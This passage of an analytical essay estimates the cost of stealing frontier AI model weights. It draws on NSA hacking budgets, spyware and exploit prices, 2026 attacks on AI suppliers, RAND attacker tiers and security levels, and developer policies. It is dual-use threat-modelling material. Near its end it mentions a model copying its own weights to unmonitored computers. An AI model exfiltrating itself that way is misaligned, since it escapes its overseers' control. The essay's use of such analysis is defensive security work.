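| Implanted machines in full use, 2011 | 8,448 | $73,000 |
| Accesses cited in intelligence reports, 2013 target | 750–800 | $810,000–870,000 |
| Offensive operations, 2011 | 231 | $2.7 million |

The first two counts come from Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries*. It is accurate to say that the NSA spent $8,900 per hacked computer or $2.7 million per operation, but the first figure is especially misleading as a price because many of the implants dated from earlier years. GENIE already controlled over 21,200 implants in 2008, according to SecurityWeek, so the $8,900 combines the yearly cost of keeping old implants with the cost of installing new ones. The third row is perhaps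 the closest to what a buyer of intelligence wants, since it counts only access that produced something worth reporting.

The same method gives an estimate of labour per operation. In 2011 GENIE had 1,566 civilian and military positions (the staff of 1,870 that Techdirt reports is the budget's figure for 2013). It also spent about $405 million on contractors, which would have added about 2,000 people if all of it had paid for labour at $200,000 per person-year. The total would then be 15 or 16 person-years per operation. The true figure was probably lower, because contractors also supply equipment and software, and GENIE's staff also looked after tens of thousands of implants. The central case in the illustrative budget assumes 20 person-years.

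The $2.7 million leaves out some costs. GENIE's budget doesn't include the pay of its military staff. Where the NSA couldn't get in remotely, it sent people to plant hardware or software on site, usually with help from other agencies, which may have paid for their part from their own budgets. The omission is probably largest for these on-site operations, which most resemble an attack on a hardened developer.

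The NSA's average of $2.7 million should be compared with the $8.8 million for one attempt if the 231 operations include failures, and with the $29 million if they all succeeded. The average is much lower than either figure, as expected, because the NSA usually breaks into computers with "existing tools/implants and infrastructure", according to the budget.

An average also hides how spending varied between operations. If 221 of the operations had cost $0.5 million each, the other ten could have cost $50 million each without changing the total. The $2.7 million average would then be about five times the cost of a routine operation and a small fraction of the cost of each of the other ten, so an analyst who compared a weight theft with it would not be comparing the theft with any actual operation.

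Nearly three-quarters of the 231 operations were against top-priority targets, according to SecurityWeek, and the NSA wanted 55 to 60 percent of GENIE's reporting to come from "hard targets". Neither figure shows that the targets' computers were well secured, so the average may not be a fair guide to a hardened developer. An adversary's priority as a target depends on what it knows. In intelligence work, a hard target is a country or group that is difficult to spy on, and its ministries may still run badly maintained computers.

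The budget contains one figure close to the price of a single operation. It records a saving of $3.4 million from the end of a one-year effort to deliver equipment with implants to al-Qaeda through its supply chain. The figure may leave out staff pay, and the budget doesn't show whether the effort worked. Still, the figure suggests the NSA could run a specialised, physical operation for a few million dollars on top of what it already had. That is consistent with the earlier example, in which a state that already owned most of its tools paid $7 million for one more attempt.

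All these figures are well over a decade old. Since then, AI has made operator time cheaper, while encryption, hardware security and monitoring have improved. Adjusting for inflation alone would not account for these changes.

### Prices for finished access

Some governments buy access from contractors, whose fees give a price for the whole job. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists a leaked contract in which the Chinese company i-Soon charged $55,000 for breaking into a Vietnamese economic ministry. That is about half of what Crowdfense offers for a single exploit against a Fortinet firewall. The contractor presumably used tools it already had, public flaws that the ministry hadn't patched, or no exploit. The $55,000 pays for about two and a half person-years of work at the average wage on Conti's payroll, but less than ten weeks at $300,000 a year.

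A contractor can also choose what to sell. If it spends $20,000 on each of twenty ministries, gets into ten and sells access to each of those for $55,000, it makes a profit of $150,000, and the contracts show only the ten successes. A customer who wants the weights of one named company can't accept a different company. The fee would have to cover the chance of failure at that company, and a contractor that doubted it could succeed might refuse the work at any price.

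NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, charged more. Its leaked 2016 price list has a $500,000 installation fee and a $650,000 fee to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone. A hundred additional phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. This $8,000 is the customer's marginal cost per phone, and it is so low because NSO's exploits work on almost any phone of the same type.

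Actual contracts were often far larger. The compilation lists one for $32 million with Mexico's attorney general in 2014 and one for $55 million with Saudi Arabia in 2017, though the Saudi figure comes from one newspaper's report. In Ghana, a reseller paid NSO $5.5 million and charged the government $8 million, so almost a third of the final price was the reseller's markup. One large contract can also distort an average. Mexico's 31 Pegasus contracts totaled $61 million, or about $2 million each, but if the $32 million contract was among them, the other thirty averaged less than $1 million.

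These prices depend on what each government was willing to pay and on how many customers shared the cost of research. A company that spends $40 million a year on research and has forty customers needs only $1 million a year from each to cover it. An exploit for the software that one AI developer wrote to manage its own clusters has perhaps one buyer, who must pay for all the research, including the months that produced nothing. A service price can therefore be far below the cost of equivalent work against a hardened developer, even if the contractor's profit margin is generous.

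A private contractor may also have to pay damages after an operation. In 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $444,700 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages for attacks on its users. A judge cut the punitive damages to $4 million unless WhatsApp wanted a new trial. The jury's punitive award was more than twice the revenue from all of Mexico's contracts. Contractors who expect to be sued should charge more, while an intelligence service has much less reason to fear a civil suit.

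### Thefts from AI developers and their suppliers

The most relevant check would be the cost of an actual theft of frontier weights. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed case as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cited can't serve as this check, because the people who leaked the weights had received them legitimately and didn't have to break through a hardened perimeter. Ding is not known to have taken any weights from Google.

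The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that theft is expensive. Attackers may not have thought the weights worth the trouble, or may have succeeded without anyone finding out. If there had been three successful thefts, each with a 20 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 51 percent chance that none had become public.

Suppliers have had a worse year. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter on a wave of attacks in 2026 against software that the AI industry relies on. The attackers stole private information and put backdoors, hidden ways to get back in, on programmers' computers. Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korean hackers.

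The victims included Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic and had recently been valued at $10 billion. Hackers stole and auctioned its private data. Mercor collects work from many experts and checks their identities with personal and biometric data, so the theft exposed material that could help someone impersonate them. A person familiar with the case said Mercor had paid a ransom, but it was unclear whether the hackers would release or sell the data anyway.

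CAIS estimates that the information stolen in the wave could be worth billions of dollars. That figure measures the loss, and nobody has published what the attackers spent. They probably spent little per victim. If planting malicious code in a popular piece of software costs $1 million and the code reaches a thousand companies, the attackers spend $1,000 per company. But they don't choose most of those companies, and many will have nothing worth stealing.

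Breaking into at least one of many AI suppliers is also much easier than breaking into a particular one. An attacker who tries fifty suppliers, with a 5 percent chance at each, has a 92 percent chance of getting into at least one. Reports of these successes make the whole industry look weak, even though the same attacker would fail against any given supplier 95 percent of the time.

By CAIS's account, the hackers took training data and personal records that Mercor held on its own systems, outside the defences around any developer's weights. Mercor's loss therefore doesn't show that an estimate of $8.8 million for stealing weights is too high. But the case is directly relevant to estimating the cost of stealing training data, because the data a developer buys may be easiest to steal from the company that sold it.

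The backdoors are more worrying for weights, because a programmer's computer can be a first step towards stealing them. Suppose a backdoor gave an attacker a foothold that replaced two of the four $1 million exploits in the central budget and $1 million of the labour, and the attack on the supplier cost $0.5 million. An attempt would then cost $6.3 million instead of $8.8 million, and a success $21 million instead of $29 million. The attacker would still have to pay to get through the remaining layers. If the foothold was on the computer of someone who could copy the weights without a second person's approval, the attacker would avoid the cost of most of those layers, and an estimate in the millions would be too high for that developer.

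## Comparing the total with what attackers can spend

An estimate of what a theft costs is useful only when compared with an estimate of what attackers can spend. Analysts usually take the second estimate from the five tiers of operational capacity, which RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines as follows.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
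| OC2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
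| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state powers |

OC3 also covers insiders, who have much less money and skill than the ten professionals but already have access.

An operation belongs to a tier if it is roughly as capable as the operation in that tier's definition, so a group can count as OC4 with fewer than 100 members. Ten people whose AI agents did 90 percent of the work might match the labour of 100, though not the larger group's legal cover or access to communications networks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026, so RAND has not adjusted them for inflation or cheaper AI labour.

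### Whether the budget includes wages

RAND describes each figure as a "total budget" for "the specific operation" but does not say whether that includes staff pay. The table divides each budget by the labour to show what follows if it does and if it does not. It counts "several days" as five days, "several weeks" as six weeks, "several months" as six months, and "years" as three years.

| Tier | Person-years | Budget per person-year |
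|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0.02 | $50,000 |
| OC2 | 0.12 | $83,000 |
| OC3 | 5 | $200,000 |
| OC4 | 100 | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 3,000 | $333,000 |

If an OC4 operation's $10 million budget includes wages, it can pay its 100 people at most $100,000 each for the year, and paying that much would leave nothing for exploits. US government specialists would cost $12 million to $19.5 million, which is over the budget. The same number of people at the average wage on Conti's payroll would cost about $2.2 million, leaving $7.8 million for everything else. The budget could therefore include wages if the attacker is a state with low wages, but not if it is a rich one.

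RAND's feasibility scores suggest that the experts did not expect attackers to buy everything from these budgets. RAND gives OC4 a 60 to 80 percent chance of having direct access to zero-days at scale. Fifty zero-days at $500,000 each would cost two and a half times OC4's $10 million budget, and a single exploit at an offer price of $5 million would take half of it. Even OC2, with $10,000, has a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, although $10,000 is the bottom of the published price range. These attackers must be finding flaws themselves or using ones their organisation already has.

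The budget more plausibly covers only what an operation spends beyond its existing staff and infrastructure. RAND does not confirm this, so an analyst should compare the total with the tiers both with and without the cost of that staff and infrastructure.

### Where the illustrative totals fall

The table places the earlier invented totals on RAND's scale, with wages included. The last three rows assume that the attacker pays for everything again after each failure.

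| Estimate | Total | Lowest tier that can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, low | $1.24 million | OC4 |
| One attempt, central | $8.8 million | OC4 |
| One attempt, high | $43 million | OC5 |
| Expected cost of a success, low | $2.5 million | OC4 |
| Expected cost of a success, central | $29 million | OC5 |
| Expected cost of a success, high | $430 million | OC5 |

Small errors in these estimates can change which tier an attack falls into. The low estimate for one attempt is only $240,000 above the OC3 ceiling. A true cost 14 percent above the central estimate would exceed the OC4 ceiling, and none of the estimate's components is known to within 14 percent. The separate contractor route, at $1 million, is exactly at the boundary between OC3 and OC4.

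The comparison also depends on whether the tier's budget includes wages. If it doesn't, an analyst should compare the budget only with the cost of exploits, human sources and infrastructure, and compare the labour separately with the tier's staff. On the central estimate, one attempt then costs $4.8 million and takes 20 of OC4's 100 person-years. If the attacker loses everything after each failure, the expected cost of a success is $16 million, which is still too much for OC4. But if the exploits and infrastructure survive, a success is expected to take about $6 million and 67 person-years, both within OC4's limits. With wages included, the same case costs $19 million and requires an OC5 budget.

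An OC4 attacker who cannot afford the expected $29 million may still succeed, since $10 million covers one attempt under the central estimates, with a 30 percent chance of success. A leading state, which can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, could also direct four of them at the same developer without any one exceeding the OC4 budget. It would spend about $35 million in total and, if the attempts were independent, have a 76 percent chance of at least one success.

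### The gap between $10 million and $1 billion

The most an attacker can spend rises a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, and most plausible totals for a hardened developer fall between those two limits. An intrusion estimated at $29 million and one estimated at $430 million are both too expensive for OC4 and affordable for OC5, so the comparison does not show that the second costs fifteen times as much.

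In the simulation of the illustrative budget, if the inputs vary independently, about 97 percent of the results lie between $10 million and $1 billion, and the other 3 percent are below $10 million. If the strength of the developer's defences determines the exploit price, the labour and the chance of success together, about 19 percent are below $10 million. The estimated chance that OC4 can afford the theft therefore depends heavily on how the analyst assumes the inputs are related.

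None of the simulated results exceeds $1 billion, the OC5 ceiling. Even at $43 million an attempt, the expected cost of a successful intrusion would pass that ceiling only if the chance of success were below 4.3 percent. An estimate built from ordinary component prices will almost never show that an intrusion is too expensive for an OC5 attacker.

Real attackers' budgets can fall inside the gap. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. On that budget, North Korea could not put $1 billion into one theft, but $29 million would be 4 to 7 percent of its yearly spending. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a $1 billion operation would have taken more than a quarter of that amount. RAND describes its tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so an analyst who has a figure for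 a particular attacker's budget should use it instead of the nearest ceiling.

Raising the cost of an intrusion above $10 million can still help a developer. Leading states run only a handful of OC5 operations, so a theft that costs $29 million has to be among a state's few highest priorities, at least if the state won't pay for repeated smaller attempts. That protection disappears if the state ranks AI above its other targets.

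Money also explains only part of the difference between the two tiers. Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, six have feasibility scores that rise by two points from OC4 to OC5. Three involve people: planting job candidates, pressuring the organisation, and gaining access with its approval. Two involve getting into buildings, by evading physical access controls or by armed break-in. The sixth is reaching computers with no connection to outside networks. Most of these capabilities take years to develop, so a group that received $1 billion would not immediately become an OC5 attacker.

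### The comparison at marginal cost

RAND lists an attacker's existing resources separately from its budget, so comparing the full cost of an operation with a tier's budget limit can count resources the attacker is already assumed to have. The estimate should include only the additional costs of the operation.

The state in the earlier example owns the infrastructure and three of the four $1 million exploits. Each attempt costs it $7 million, or $3 million excluding staff wages. If the budget excludes wages, $10 million pays for three attempts, which use 60 of the 100 person-years. At a 30 percent chance each, the state has a 66 percent chance of at least one success. If the same budget must also cover wages, it pays for only one attempt.

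The change is smaller if the staff could do equally valuable work elsewhere. At $7 million an attempt, the state can still afford only one, and the expected cost of a success is about $23 million. How the estimate counts staff time can therefore determine whether the developer appears to be within reach of a routine state operation.

An OC3 gang also gains if its staff are salaried. The contractor route includes $600,000 of labour, so such a gang might need only the remaining $400,000 in new money for each attempt. It could then try twice within its $1 million budget. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, the gang would have a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

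### Another scale: the money needed to join a tier

In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources. It gave each tier a "nominal investment", meaning what it costs to operate at that level at all.

Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit known flaws. Those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones, and Tier IV attackers work in larger, well-organised teams. Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected products, for example by altering hardware before delivery. Tier VI attackers can also combine hacking with spies and close physical access, and have the resources to run many such operations at once.

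The board's example of a high-tier operation is Project Gunman. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen altered IBM typewriters reached American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad and sent Soviet listening posts nearly everything typed on them. The Americans learned of the operation only through a tip from another intelligence service. About 25 NSA engineers then worked six days a week, using X-rays to find the modification. An analyst could infer very little about who was capable of this operation from the cost of sixteen typewriters and their hidden parts.

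The board's billions are close to the fixed cost of building a capability, while RAND's $1 billion is a limit on what one operation can spend. If a state invests $5 billion in a capability and uses it in 500 operations, the investment averages $10 million per operation. A Tier VI state can therefore run an operation that fits within OC4.

A cheap attack can also come from a strong attacker. The Defense Science Board observed that advanced attackers use the simplest method that works, partly to keep their best techniques secret. It put the price of an attack toolkit on the underground market at $40 to $4,000, and reported that Pentagon test teams could badly disrupt military exercises with tools anyone could download. If a developer leaves a $1 million route open, it should expect well-funded states as well as criminals to use it.

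The board considered it impossible to defend fully against Tiers V and VI, so it recommended deterrence as well as defence. Deterrence affects whether an attacker thinks the operation is worth the consequences, not whether the attacker can afford it.

### What stolen weights are worth

An attacker who can afford to steal the weights may still have no reason to try. The attacker's budget limits the number of attempts, but whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on what the weights are worth to the attacker. If one attempt costs $8.8 million and succeeds 30 percent of the time, the attacker breaks even when the weights are worth about $29 million. The budget should therefore be compared with the $8.8 million, and the value of the weights with the $29 million.

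Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists reasons to doubt that the weights are worth much. A thief could not easily sell public access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. If free open-weight models are only a few months behind, the thief is paying for a short head start.

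The thief's head start shrinks while the theft is in progress. Suppose a state values exclusive use of a model at $10 million a month, and an equally good open model appears six months after release. Stealing the weights on the first day is worth $60 million, but stealing them after four months is worth only $20 million, less than an expected cost of $29 million. If a limit on copying made the theft take 20 months, as in RAND's SL3 example, the thief would finish long after the open model appeared, though compressing the copy could shorten the theft enough to restore most of the value.

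Buying access is another substitute for theft. A thief can use the model without restrictions, monitoring or the risk of losing an account, but has to pay for the computers to run it. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the figure RAND cited in 2024, generating a trillion tokens would cost $5 million. A user who wants only ordinary answers gains little by stealing the model.

The training cost gives a higher value, at least to someone who would otherwise have to train a similar model. RAND's figure of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra is about seven times the $29 million. But the computing power needed for a given performance has halved every eight months, and if training costs fell at the same rate, reproducing a $200 million model would cost less than $29 million after about 22 months.

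The comparison also depends on which training cost an analyst uses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 model's final training run at $5.6 million, which is less than the central estimate for one attempt at theft. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million, and one attempt at theft would cost about 6 percent of that.

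The best case for a high value concerns unreleased models. No customer can buy access to them, and open models may be much further behind them. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. If a rival spent $100 million a month on research and the stolen model had that effect, each month's work would have cost $500 million without it. The gain of $400 million a month would cover the $29 million in a little over two days. The gain would probably be smaller, because the rival would also need enough chips for the extra experiments.

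States also pay for military and political advantages that have no market price. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* compares securing weights with protecting the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. China stole many of the plans. The comparison supports the claim that states will steal very valuable technology even when its owner has strong reasons to protect it. It is a weaker guide to how much they would pay, because a fighter's design stays useful for decades, whereas a model can fall behind within a year.

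Banerjee guesses that other states might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, though he doubts that the weights have much financial value. If the guess were right, even a private thief would profit on average, since a 30 percent chance of $100 million is worth $30 million and the attempt costs $8.8 million. But the thief would need a buyer willing to risk a diplomatic dispute. Developers can also train a model to respond to a secret phrase, which would identify a stolen copy if anyone offered it to the public.

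A few possible thieves don't care about resale. An activist might want to publish the weights. Banerjee also includes the model itself among the possible thieves, since it might copy its weights to computers that nobody monitors. RAND defines its tiers by people and money, so they don't cover this last case.

A cost of $29 million probably deters a thief who wants to resell a model that is already public. It is unlikely to deter a state that wants an unreleased model for research or military use, because the model could be worth many times more to that state.

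### Experts disagree about the top levels

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, and differed over SL3 mainly in the details. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. RAND reported that some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also debated heatedly whether to limit how much data can leave a system. Some called such limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The experts agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which ones contribute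 most to security.

A cost estimate can show where two experts disagree. Suppose both accept $43 million as the price of one attempt by a leading state against an SL3 developer, but one gives the attempt a 2 percent chance of success and the other gives it 60 percent. The first calculates an expected cost per success of $2.15 billion and concludes that the developer is safe even from OC5. The second calculates $72 million and concludes that SL3 is hopeless. Because they agree about prices, more research on exploit markets would not bring them closer. They need evidence about the chance of success, such as results from realistic tests by skilled teams.

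Sometimes experts may disagree only in their choice of words. A $72 million operation would use about 7 percent of an OC5 budget. One expert might call that a serious obstacle, because the state could have spent the money on seven OC4 operations, and another might call it trivial. If both wrote down the figure, they would see that they expect the same thing to happen.

An estimate can also clarify the debate over access. Using the earlier figures, experts can argue about the assumed 2 percent chance that each person with access would help a thief, or about whether cutting access from fifty people to ten is worth the lost productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that much of the later disagreement about protecting insights concerned the second question. Experts who wanted strict measures mostly accepted that they were expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly accepted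 the need for security.

The estimate cannot show which expert is right about SL4 or SL5, because its most important input, the chance of success, has to come from the same experts. Proof that SL5 can be built would not settle the question either. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities, with hardware that lets data flow only one way and formally verified protocols between separate parts of the system. Such a design makes the defence easier to price, but only tests against a working facility could show how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it.

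### Levels instead of prices in developers' policies

Developers' policies can describe security by the attackers it should stop, without naming a price. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could substitute for rare experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and the same level for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

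In the second case, the aim is to keep even users backed by the most capable states from becoming much more dangerous by stealing the weights. SL4 may not be enough for that, because RAND did not design it to stop those states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation. Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime for the industry. An international agreement could therefore lower the recommended level without changing the cost of any attack.

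Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. Its own plans include maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections and funding ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. Some of its other commitments apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that this is because a company that accepted costly measures alone might fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place.

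The policy gives one rough budget, describing a well-resourced weapons team as, for example, a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs. That money has to cover the whole weapons programme. A team with $5 million could not afford the central $8.8 million attempt, and the $1 million contractor route would take a fifth of its funds. For this attacker, closing the contractor route may matter more than making the $8.8 million attempt harder.

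Security levels are also easier to verify than cost estimates. A RAND study of compliance in high-risk industries identifies verification as one of four foundations of an effective regime, alongside leadership, security requirements and enforcement. An inspector can check whether a developer has four independent security layers and whether hardware limits the flow of data. To check a claim that an intrusion would cost $29 million, the inspector would have to examine every assumption behind the number, including the guess that seven attempts in ten fail.
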